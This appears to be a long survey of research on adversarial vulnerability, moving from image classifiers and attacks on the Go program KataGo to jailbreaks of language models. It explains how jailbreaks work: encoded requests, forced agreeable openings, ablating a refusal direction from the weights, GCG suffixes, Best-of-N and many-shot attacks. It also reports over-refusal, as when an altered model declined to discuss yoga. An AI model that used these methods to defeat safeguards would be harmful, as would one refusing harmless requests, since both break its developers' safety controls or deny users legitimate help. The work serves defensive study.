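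Each side was therefore mostly claiming that something exists, and both claims can be true. They still disagree about definitions. Nakkiran considers the formal definition of a non-robust feature empty because every set of images has such features, whatever its structure. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both kinds of attack and calls the second kind "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights.

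The distinction matters to a defender because it affects who can use an attack. An attacker without access to the target has to rely on attacks that transfer, which mostly exploit shared patterns, while one who has the weights can also search for accidents. A developer who removed every fragile pattern from the training data could therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker with the weights.

### When a network stores more features than it has room for

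A rival explanation is based on how the network stores features. Each internal layer represents an image as a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in this space. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so strengthening one feature changes the readings of others. This effect is called *interference*. Interference does little harm on ordinary images because only a few features are present at once.

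As a sketch, suppose a small network sorts the bicycle shop's product photographs and stores three features in two dimensions. A bell is the direction (0, 1), a lamp is (0.6, 0.8) and a glove is (1, 0). The network adds up the directions, each weighted by the evidence for that feature, to get a point h. It then reads feature j as

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over the other features i,

where vⱼ is the feature's direction and aⱼ the evidence for it. The sum on the right is the interference.

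| | Bell | Lamp | Glove | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph: evidence | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Ordinary photograph: reading | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 | Bell |
| Altered photograph: evidence | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | |
| Altered photograph: reading | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.40 | Lamp |

The attacker has added a faint trace of glove, and the network answers "lamp", although the photograph contains no evidence of a lamp. The attacker could reach the point where the answer flips by changing all three features at once, with a change of size ‖δ‖ = 0.30. If the network had three dimensions, one for each feature, the smallest such change would be 0.71. The photograph would then contain as much evidence of a lamp as of a bell, so "lamp" would no longer be a mistake.

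Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn to crowd features in this way. They trained networks to compress artificial features and then reconstruct them. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, spaced like the points of a pentagon. In a larger set of such models, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as this crowding, called superposition, formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much of the vulnerability of practical networks superposition explains.

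Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. They trained 30 toy networks, each compressing 100 features into 20 dimensions, and varied how rare the features were from network to network. Rarer features led to more superposition and usually to greater vulnerability, except for a dip where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. They then trained a second set of networks on attacks as well as ordinary inputs. These networks were more robust and had less superposition. Many were also more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter too.

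The evidence from a practical image classifier, ResNet18, is weaker. Gorton and Lewis could not change its superposition directly or even measure it. As a proxy, they used the error in a second network's reconstruction of the classifier's internal activity from a small number of features. The error was lower for versions of ResNet18 trained to resist attack. They take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other cause. But training a network to resist attack may change its internal activity in other ways that make it easier to reconstruct, so the result is suggestive at best.

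Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the theory to predict what an attack would look like. In their toy networks, the best way to turn class j into class k is to change each input feature in proportion to

vᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ),

where vᵢ is the direction that stores the feature and w the direction from which the network reads a class. In the shop's example, where the two sets of directions are the same, this gives 0.6 for the glove, 0.2 for the lamp and −0.2 for the bell. The largest change goes to the glove, which is neither the true answer nor the false one. The attacks that PGD found matched the predicted ones closely, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes scored zero. When the network had enough dimensions for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial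 examples at all.

They also found a different source of transfer in the training data. When features occurred independently, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When there was a strong pattern of features occurring together, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then tested image classifiers with a narrow layer added just before the final answer. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, a two-dimensional layer gave a correlation of 0.89 between the predicted and actual effects of an attack on the other classes, compared with 0.16 for a ten-dimensional layer. The two-dimensional layer also reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 89.3% to 58.7%, which would make the network impractical for most uses. But the researchers got a correlation of 0.79 without a narrow layer by strengthening a common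 training penalty on large weights, which made the network use fewer of its dimensions. They conclude that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples but not necessary for them.

Superposition and fragile patterns could both contribute to adversarial vulnerability. According to Gorton and Lewis, superposition can even explain the relabelling experiment, if the alterations contain interfering mixtures of individually useful features. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the fragility to the pattern itself, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how each stores it. A decisive test would reduce superposition in a practical classifier without changing its training data, then attack it again, but Gorton and Lewis had no method for reducing superposition in this way.

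### Beating a superhuman Go program

An attacker can target a Go program by playing legal moves, rather than by altering an image. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations.

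The attacker was another Go program, trained only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but had no access to the network's weights, so the attack was between black-box and white-box. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it started to win.

The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and trained a new attacker. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it whole.

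The amount of search is measured in *visits* per move, and later work puts the superhuman threshold at about 64.

| Attack | Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pass | Original | No search | 99.9% |
| Encirclement | With the passing rule | No search | 100% of 1,048 games |
| Encirclement | With the passing rule | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Encirclement | Original | 10 million | 72% |

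More search helped, but even at ten million visits KataGo lost most of its games. The attackers were poor players in general and lost to human amateurs. They won by exploiting particular weaknesses, and researchers would have learned much less about KataGo from attackers that were simply better at Go.

Wang and colleagues report that human experts learned the encirclement attack and consistently beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The attacking program also beat Go programs it had never trained against. Different programs therefore shared the weakness, whereas Nakkiran's images exploited accidents in one network's weights and did not transfer to other networks.

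### Three attempts to repair the weakness

Human players easily learn to defend a ring of stones, so a superhuman program might be expected to do the same. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

KataGo's developers had already tried the first defence. From December 2022, they started a small share of the program's practice games from positions taken from the encirclement attack. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues retrained that attacker against the repaired program and raised the attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had used. They also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones for no benefit.

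For the second defence, the researchers spent nine rounds alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The final version of KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games against attacks it had trained against, but new attackers still beat it. One of them had less than 5% of KataGo's computing power and had not trained against any of the intermediate versions.

| Version of KataGo | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
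|---|---|---|---|
| Extra practice positions, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Extra practice positions, December 2023 | Encirclement | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra practice positions, May 2024 | Larger encirclement | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Encirclement, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Encirclement, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |

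The defences helped somewhat, since the separate attacker did less well when KataGo searched further and took more compute to train for those conditions. But nearly all the reliable attacks were still encirclements, with slight changes to the shape of the ring or the group inside it. People find these variations similar and about equally easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues conclude that KataGo never learned the general idea of a ring-shaped group, even after many games decided by such groups. They infer this from how the program plays, but a program that had learned the idea should have coped with small changes of shape.

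The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's *convolutional* network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and might therefore have had trouble recognising a large ring as one object. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program that instead used a *vision transformer*, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It also lost to encirclement attacks, so the weakness does not depend on having a convolutional network. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never see a ring used against it and may settle on a way of judging groups that usually works. They did not test this by training a similar program against more varied opponents.

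### From images and Go to language models

KataGo shows that a system can far outperform people on average without being hard to defeat. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should have been a favourable case for robustness, since the attacker has few legal moves and the program trains against an opponent from the start. KataGo's vulnerability even there is a reason to doubt that greater ability alone will make language models robust, but we can't use it to estimate how often they will fail.

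The suspected cause of KataGo's weakness may not apply to language models. A language model learns from text by a great many people, including arguments, tricks and lies, so its training covers far more varied behaviour than that of a program that plays only itself. A chatbot can also decline to answer, and its developer can put a filter in front of it. KataGo has to keep choosing moves until the game ends, and one serious blunder can lose the game.

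The image experiments are hard to apply to jailbreaks mainly because they depend on what counts as a small change. Ilyas and colleagues could call a pattern fragile because the attacker reversed it without altering what a person would see. But a jailbreak can be visible to a person, and the customer who tricks the shop's assistant into naming Northgate Bikes may write a long and obviously strange message. The assistant's reply also has no true label to contradict. Fragile patterns in text might still help some attacks work, but the relabelling experiment would have to be redesigned to detect them.

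Superposition has a more direct counterpart in language models. Stevinson and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using an internal list of 4,096 numbers, so the directions for different tokens cannot all be at right angles. This is the basic condition for interference. However, they attacked only toy networks and image classifiers, and a jailbreak could succeed for reasons unrelated to interference.

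## Experiments that trace why language models fail under attack

Unlike a misled image classifier, a jailbroken chatbot usually does something it is able to do, so an explanation of a jailbreak has to show why the chatbot didn't refuse. Researchers first looked for causes in how developers train chatbots, then in the activity inside the network.

### Two proposed causes in training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that jailbreaks exploit *competing objectives* and *mismatched generalisation*. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a message that makes these objectives conflict. Generalisation is mismatched because safety training uses fewer and less varied examples than the text from which a model learns its abilities, so the model may have abilities that the safety training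 never covered.

Both could affect the bicycle shop's assistant. A customer might insist on a cheerful reply without the words "sorry" or "can't", which makes it harder for the assistant to decline to name a rival. Or the customer might ask in Welsh, even though all the developer's training examples about rivals were in English.

Wei and colleagues designed attacks around each cause and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all released by spring 2023. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming, some of them adapted, and labelled the replies by hand. They also tested altered versions of some attacks. For example, if asking the model to begin its reply agreeably works because refusals rarely follow such an opening, asking it to begin with a neutral greeting should work less well. The table shows how many of the 32 requests each version succeeded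 on.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Ask for an agreeable opening | 7 | 0 |
| Ask for a neutral greeting instead | 2 | 0 |
| Forbid the usual wording of refusals | 8 | 5 |
| Reverse those rules | 0 | 0 |
| Encode both request and reply | 11 | 12 |
| Encode the request only | 3 | 0 |
| Encode the reply only | 2 | 1 |

The altered versions are interventions on the prompt. Reversing the rules about wording removed every success on both models, which is good evidence that the content of the rules mattered and not just the presence of a long list of instructions. On GPT-4, the agreeable opening succeeded seven times and the greeting twice, which is a small difference. The agreeable opening never worked on Claude, so the comparison there was uninformative.

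The researchers also used the two causes to predict new failures. An attack that combined several of these ideas succeeded on 30 of the 32 requests against GPT-4 and 26 against Claude. On 317 further requests, which they did not look at until they had collected the results, it succeeded 93% of the time against GPT-4 and 87% against Claude.

However, an attack can work for a different reason from the one that inspired it. Encoded requests might succeed because the safety training contained no encoded text, or because decoding makes the model worse at recognising harm. To distinguish these explanations, a developer could train two copies of a model, include encoded requests in the safety training of only one, and attack both. Wei and colleagues could not retrain commercial models and described their confirmation as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities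 in Large Language Models* (2025) still called their account a "prominent hypothesis".

### Searching for kinds of request

A successful prompt has many properties, and the transcript does not show which of them caused the failure. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for whole categories of request, described in plain language, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." In this work, which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, they tested seven models against 12 rules drawn from the company's published principles for Claude, including rules against sexism and against encouraging crime.

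The researchers trained two small models on 1.4 million messages from public collections. One writes categories, and the other writes realistic messages that fit a given category. To test category c, a program draws 16 messages, collects the target's replies and has a scoring model rate how badly each reply breaks the rule. The category's score is the average,

R(c) = (1/16) Σ r(xᵢ, yᵢ).

Rahn and colleagues then compared two ways of searching for high scores. The first uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes categories but keeps the model that writes messages fixed, so the messages remain natural even as the categories get worse for the target. The second keeps a pool of the worst exchanges so far, asks a strong language model what their messages have in common, and tries new messages that share some or all of those properties.

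Each search could send 102,400 messages to the target. With the same number of messages, a baseline that drew categories at random could test about 6,400 categories. Both searches beat this baseline in every comparison. For the rule about AI supremacy, for example, the baseline's best category scored 2.87 against the open model Llama-3.1-8B, while the two searches reached 11.7 and 10.9. These scores have no natural unit and are not failure rates.

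Many of the worst categories described people trying to jailbreak the model. The researchers added a filter that rejected messages openly asking for bad behaviour, and the remaining failures were more surprising. GPT-4.1 Mini often included improvised weapons and home-made alcohol when users asked for a list of prison survival items. Claude Opus 4.1 suggested insurance fraud when asked for ten brief ideas for "grey market" car businesses, although the grey market is legal. When asked for an essay on the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about a childhood in China as if it were its own.

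A category explains more than a single prompt partly because it predicts what will happen with messages nobody has sent. It also says something about ordinary use. A category's contribution to the average failure rate A is

(share of real messages in the category) × (average V(x) within it).

If one customer message in 10,000 fits the category and 30% of those messages cause a violation, the category adds three violations per 100,000 messages.

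A tester can also check which properties of a category of messages cause the failure. Suppose the shop's assistant names a rival in reply to 30 of 100 messages that ask, in Spanish, for a numbered list of places to find a discontinued part. The tester changes one property at a time, such as the language or the list format, and sees how often the assistant still names a rival.

| Messages | Replies naming a rival, per 100 |
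|---|---|
| Spanish, numbered list, discontinued part | 30 |
| English, numbered list, discontinued part | 28 |
| Spanish, no list, discontinued part | 4 |
| Spanish, numbered list, part in stock | 0 |

The list and the topic matter, but the language hardly does. Rahn and colleagues report a real interaction of this kind, in which questions about the future of technology were far more likely to produce text about AI ruling humanity if the user wrote in Chinese and asked for a sequential list.

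This identifies what in the message triggers the failure but not why it does. The researchers suspect the explanation is the one *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes. Developers refine a chatbot on many separate sets of examples, each meant to teach one behaviour, and the model also learns accidental patterns in them. For example, a model may reject a true statement because of the format of the question. Murray and colleagues built one tool to find such behaviours and another to trace them to particular training examples.

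*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a harmless example of how a pattern in training data can predict a new behaviour. In the training data for the open model Tülu 3, answers to mathematics problems often included the words "I hope it is correct", especially when the problem had several parts or a named character. When given coding problems, the model also used the phrase more often on those with several parts and a character than on simpler ones. Retraining the model without that pattern would test the cause more directly.

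Rahn and colleagues suggest that developers could use bad categories to write new training examples, but they left this for later work. So far they have used their method to predict failures but not to fix them.

### Refusal as a direction inside the model

Researchers look for directions in a language model's internal activity, as they do in an image classifier's. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a direction for each of 13 open models by taking the difference between the model's average activity on harmful requests and its average on harmless ones.

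A difference in averages is only a correlation, so they tested whether the direction causes refusal by erasing it from the models' activity on 100 harmful requests and adding it on 100 harmless ones. As a toy example, if the activity is (3, 1) and the direction is (1, 0), erasing the direction leaves (0, 1). The models refused nearly all the harmful requests without the intervention, but largely stopped refusing when the direction was erased. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga could be dangerous.

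The explanation predicted that a model would fail if someone with access to its weights changed them to remove the direction permanently. A customer typing into the shop's chat window could not do this. The altered Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2% of the test requests. The altered Llama-2 7B did so for only 22.6% when the tests included its standard instructions, but for 79.9% when they did not. The models' scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, although their scores on a test of truthfulness fell by a few points.

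Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what the direction represents. It might be refusal itself, or something that leads to refusal, such as danger. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues later found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the harmfulness signal remained. If so, those jailbreaks do not work by making a harmful request look harmless to the model.

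Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the idea that a single direction controls refusal. They used gradients, rather than comparisons of averages, to search for directions that controlled refusal when erased or added. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions whose mixtures also controlled refusal, though mixtures of many directions were less reliable.

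Directions at right angles can still depend on one another. When the researchers erased one of two perpendicular directions, the other became weaker in later layers, because each layer recombines the output of the one before. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if erasing either one left the strength of the other unchanged at every layer, and several directions passed this stricter test. In the small model Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of these directions at once made more attacks succeed, and erasing four or more produced a higher success rate than erasing the single direction computed from averages. Erasing several directions computed from averages at different layers brought no such gain.

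They also optimised suffixes both to produce an agreeable opening and to suppress an independent direction, and 36% of the attacks succeeded. This shows that text can suppress the direction, but because the suffixes also aimed for an agreeable opening, the experiment doesn't show how many of the successes depended on suppressing it.

The two sets of results are compatible. Arditi and colleagues showed that erasing one direction is enough to disable most refusals, and Wollschläger and colleagues showed that erasing other directions can do the same. The second group optimised all their directions for the same target answers, so the directions may be less distinct than they appear, and there may be others that this search could not find.

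*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear. The directions differed, but pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and wrongly refusing more harmless ones. The paper attributes this similarity to a shared core of internal features, while other features affect the style of each kind of refusal. A developer might therefore be able to adjust refusal with one control, but a monitor that watched only one direction could miss an attack that worked through another.

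### Safety training and the first words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, asked where in a reply safety training has its effect. They took harmful answers and compared the predictions of a safety-trained model with those of the same model before that training. At position t the difference is

Dₜ = Σ p_safe(v) · log(p_safe(v) / p_base(v)), summed over every possible next token v,

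where p_safe and p_base are the two models' probabilities for v, given the request and the answer up to that point. For both model families they examined, Llama 2 and Gemma, the difference was much larger at the first few tokens than later on.

Researchers followed this observation with two interventions. First, they forced models without safety training to begin with a standard refusal phrase. Harmful replies from the base version of Llama-2-7B fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Second, they forced the safety-trained version to begin with the opening of a harmful answer. It produced harmful replies 42.1% of the time when that opening was five tokens long and 57.0% when it was 40, but almost never when it generated its own opening.

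The probability of a whole reply is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose training reduces the chance that the shop's assistant begins its reply with "Try" from 50% to 0.1%, but "Try" is still followed by "Northgate" 60% of the time. The chance of the full reply drops from 30% to 0.06%, so the assistant looks safe in ordinary tests. But an attacker who can get it to begin with "Try" will still succeed 60% of the time.

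Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example replies rarely write one that starts helping with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful continuations that would be penalized.

The account explains why GCG can succeed by aiming only at an agreeable opening, and why sampling many replies can work, since one of them may happen to skip the refusal. It also predicted a repair, which was to train the model on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. When the researchers did this with the Llama model, the success rate of the five-token attack fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. GCG's success rate on the same requests fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026),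 which uses a different training method, also links depth with resistance to forced openings.

"Shallow" describes the model's outputs better than its internal activity. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harmfulness inside the model grew stronger as a harmful reply went on, though they showed up clearly only when the researchers inserted the markers that normally introduce the model's turn. The model kept writing the answer even though its internal activity reflected the harm.

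### How optimised suffixes capture attention

The smaller effect on GCG suggests that its suffixes do more than supply an opening. Arditi and colleagues studied one suffix in one small model, Qwen 1.8B, by observation only. With the suffix in place, the refusal direction was about as weak for 128 harmful requests as for harmless ones, whereas random suffixes left it strong. The parts of the network that contributed most to the refusal direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

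In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested the connection by intervening. They generated 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma2-2B and combined them with 741 harmful requests. They then focused on the few fixed markers that a chat program places between the user's message and the model's reply.

Blocking the flow of information from the suffix to these markers defeated nearly all of 1,000 previously successful attacks, while blocking other routes usually made little difference. When the test was repeated with the reply already forced to begin agreeably, the block still defeated more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes. The suffix was therefore affecting more than the opening words.

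The opposite test paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same request and copied the attention output at the markers from the success to the failure. Most of the failed attacks then worked. Together, the two tests are strong evidence that, in this model, the suffixes act mainly through the markers.

The researchers also measured how far a piece of text dominates what the last marker receives. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, 1), for a total of (4, 2). The dominance of each part is its dot product with the total, divided by the total's squared length:

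suffix: (3 × 4 + 1 × 2) / (4² + 2²) = 14/20 = 70%

request: (1 × 4 + 1 × 2) / (4² + 2²) = 6/20 = 30%.

GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other text in the same place, including hand-written jailbreak instructions, and the request's contribution almost disappeared in some layers. More dominant suffixes also worked on more of the requests, but this is a correlation, and a third factor could have made some suffixes both dominant and widely effective.

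Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore tried both increasing and reducing the dominance. When they rewarded it during the search, the resulting suffixes worked on up to five times as many requests. Suppressing it inside the model cut attack success by at least half, with little loss of usefulness. Most of the experiments used Gemma2-2B, with two other small open models as checks.

### Whether all jailbreaks work in the same way

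Hand-written jailbreaks did not show the unusual dominance that GCG suffixes did, so they presumably work differently. Kirch and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, compared 35 attack methods in 10,800 attempts. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether an attack will succeed. The probes were accurate for the kinds of attack they had trained on, but not for other kinds.

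Probe accuracy shows only correlation. A probe might fail on a new family of attacks because the mechanism differs, or because it learned the wording of the old family. Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to alter the model's activity. Probes that could represent curved boundaries changed the model's behaviour more, and more reliably, than probes limited to a single direction. This supports the view that no single direction accounts for every jailbreak, which is consistent with the later results on refusal. A detector trained on role-play attacks can't be relied on to catch optimised suffixes.

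### What transfer between language models adds

As with image classifiers, an attack that transfers between language models probably exploits a weakness they share. But transfer is very uneven. For example, the suffixes that Zou and colleagues developed on open models worked far more often on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2.

Wei and colleagues' experiments help explain such gaps because they tested three models on the same 32 requests, disguised in the same ways.

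| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular role-play prompt | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Demand for short words only | 69% | 22% | 25% |
| Encoded request and reply | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| Any of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

To find out why the encoded attack failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the role-play prompt failed on Claude, Wei and colleagues sent a harmless request using each method. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not handle the encoded harmless request, and 91% of its replies to the encoded harmful requests were unclear, so it lacked the ability that the attack relies on. Claude understood the role-play prompt but refused even the harmless request inside it, which suggests that Anthropic had trained it against that kind of role play.

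An attack that transfers between models doesn't show why both are vulnerable. Two models might both comply with encoded requests because their developers left encoded text out of safety training, or because both learned a similar habit from the same public web pages. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in all 13 models, but they had to calculate it separately for each one because the direction was specific to the model. When a commercial model's weights are secret, researchers can check whether an attack transfers to it but not whether the attack works through the same mechanism.

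If an attack that works on one model fails on another, that is only weak evidence that the second model is safe. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in the set, but at least one other attack succeeded for each of the 32 requests.

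## How failure rates change with attempts, attacker skill and model size

Wei and colleagues tried 28 attacks on each request. Most real attackers can also keep trying, so a developer needs to know how quickly failures accumulate as attempts increase, and how attacker skill and model size affect that rate. Researchers have fitted curves to these relationships, and some have used the curves to forecast failures nobody has yet seen.

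### Repeated attempts

In the test with 100 rival shops, if each attempt on rival i succeeds with probability pᵢ, regardless of earlier attempts, then the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Averaging this over the 100 rivals gives the expected share of goals for which no attempt has succeeded.

If p is 0.5 for every rival, nine attempts leave 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%, unbroken. But if the rivals' chances range evenly from 0 to 1, the unbroken share is

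∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1),

which is 10% after nine attempts. A single attempt succeeds half the time in both cases.

| Attempts per goal | Unbroken if p = 0.5 everywhere | Unbroken if p ranges evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 99 | Practically 0 | 1% |
| 999 | Practically 0 | 0.1% |

After n attempts, most of the goals an attacker has not yet achieved are hard ones, with a chance of success below roughly 1/n on each attempt, so further attempts achieve them slowly.

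In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how repeated attempts affect commercial chatbots. Their program makes random changes to a harmful request, such as altering its capitalisation or scrambling some letters, and sends new versions until one draws a harmful reply. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unchanged requests sent once drew harmful replies 0.6% of the time. With random changes, the program got harmful replies to 41% of the 159 requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. The researchers checked the apparent successes by hand, because an automated judge that wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000 would almost certainly make at least one such error over 10,000 refusals.

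Chance plays a large part in these successes. When Hughes and colleagues sent the successful prompts again, the prompts worked 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

For most models, the success rate per request after N attempts roughly followed a *power law*:

−log(success rate) = a · N^(−b).

Once attacks have broken most of the requests, the left-hand side is close to the share still unbroken. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that b is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the left-hand side. If this trend continued, a million attempts would break about 93% of the requests.

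To test whether such a curve could predict success rates at higher numbers of attempts, the researchers fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and extrapolated to 10,000. For text, the forecasts missed the final success rate by 4.4 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models with the highest final rates.

### Where the power law comes from

For any single request, the unbroken probability (1 − p)ⁿ falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how the slower curve arises from the average. They confirmed the exponential fall request by request in the data of Hughes and colleagues, then proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to

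p^(b − 1).

The share of requests with a chance of success per attempt below 1/N is then proportional to N^(−b), and these are roughly the requests for which all N attempts fail. In the evenly spread example, the density is constant and b is 1. A smaller b means that more requests are very hard. The researchers also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average requires this kind of density near zero.

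The theory explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, failing faster than any power law. Every request eventually broke it within the budget, so its results had no long tail of very hard requests to slow the average.

It also suggests a way to forecast with less compute. A tester can estimate how p varies between requests and calculate the curve from that, rather than fitting a line to success rates at different numbers of attempts. On artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error by about a factor of ten.

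But according to the theory, the exponent depends partly on the test set. If the shop's developer removed the hardest rivals from the list, the curve would steepen even though the assistant had not changed. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers choose problems with a wide range of difficulty, and partly because researchers are more interested in tidy patterns. Difficulty does seem to depend partly on the request itself. In experiments by Hughes and colleagues, the order of requests by how long they took to break was similar for most pairs of models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

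### Many examples in one prompt

An attacker can also use repetition within a single message. In *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Anil and colleagues (2024) filled long prompts with examples of an assistant behaving badly, then added their own request. The attack grew more effective with more examples, following a power law up to several hundred.

This power law has a different origin because the examples are not separate attempts. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, shows similar curves for harmless tasks that Claude 2.0 learned from examples in its prompt. The attack therefore seems to use the model's ordinary ability to learn from context.

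According to Rylan Schaeffer, a co-author, further training against the attack raised the number of examples an attacker needed but left the scaling law the same. In terms of the formula, the training raised a but not b. If b were 0.5, for instance, doubling a would mean the attacker needed four times as many examples, which might fit in a longer context window. Modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one case reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

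### Forecasting failures too rare for a small test

A developer may test an assistant on 1,000 messages and then release it to people who send millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to use the small test to predict the worst of the later messages. Their forecast depends on the few messages most likely to cause a violation, whereas the power law for repeated attempts depends on the goals that are hardest to break.

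The method starts by estimating V(x), the probability that message x causes a violation, for every test message. Even a V(x) of 1% carries information about the tail. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log V(x)). A higher score means a more dangerous message.
2. Assume that the highest scores follow the *Gumbel distribution*, one of three shapes that extreme values tend towards under fairly general conditions. For high scores, the logarithm of the share of messages scoring above ψ is then a straight line, cψ + d, where c is negative.
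3. Fit c and d to the ten highest scores in the test.
4. Set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives the score to expect from the worst of n messages.

The straight line means that −log V for the worst message follows a power law in n. Suppose that in a test of the shop's assistant, the cut-off for the worst message in 100 is a V(x) of 0.01%, and the worst message in 1,000 has a V(x) of 1%. Then −log₁₀ V falls from 4 to 2. Under the power law, it halves again with each further tenfold increase in messages, so the developer can extend the pattern to larger numbers of messages.

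| Messages | −log₁₀ V for the worst message | V for the worst message |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 2 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 | 10% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.5 | 32% |

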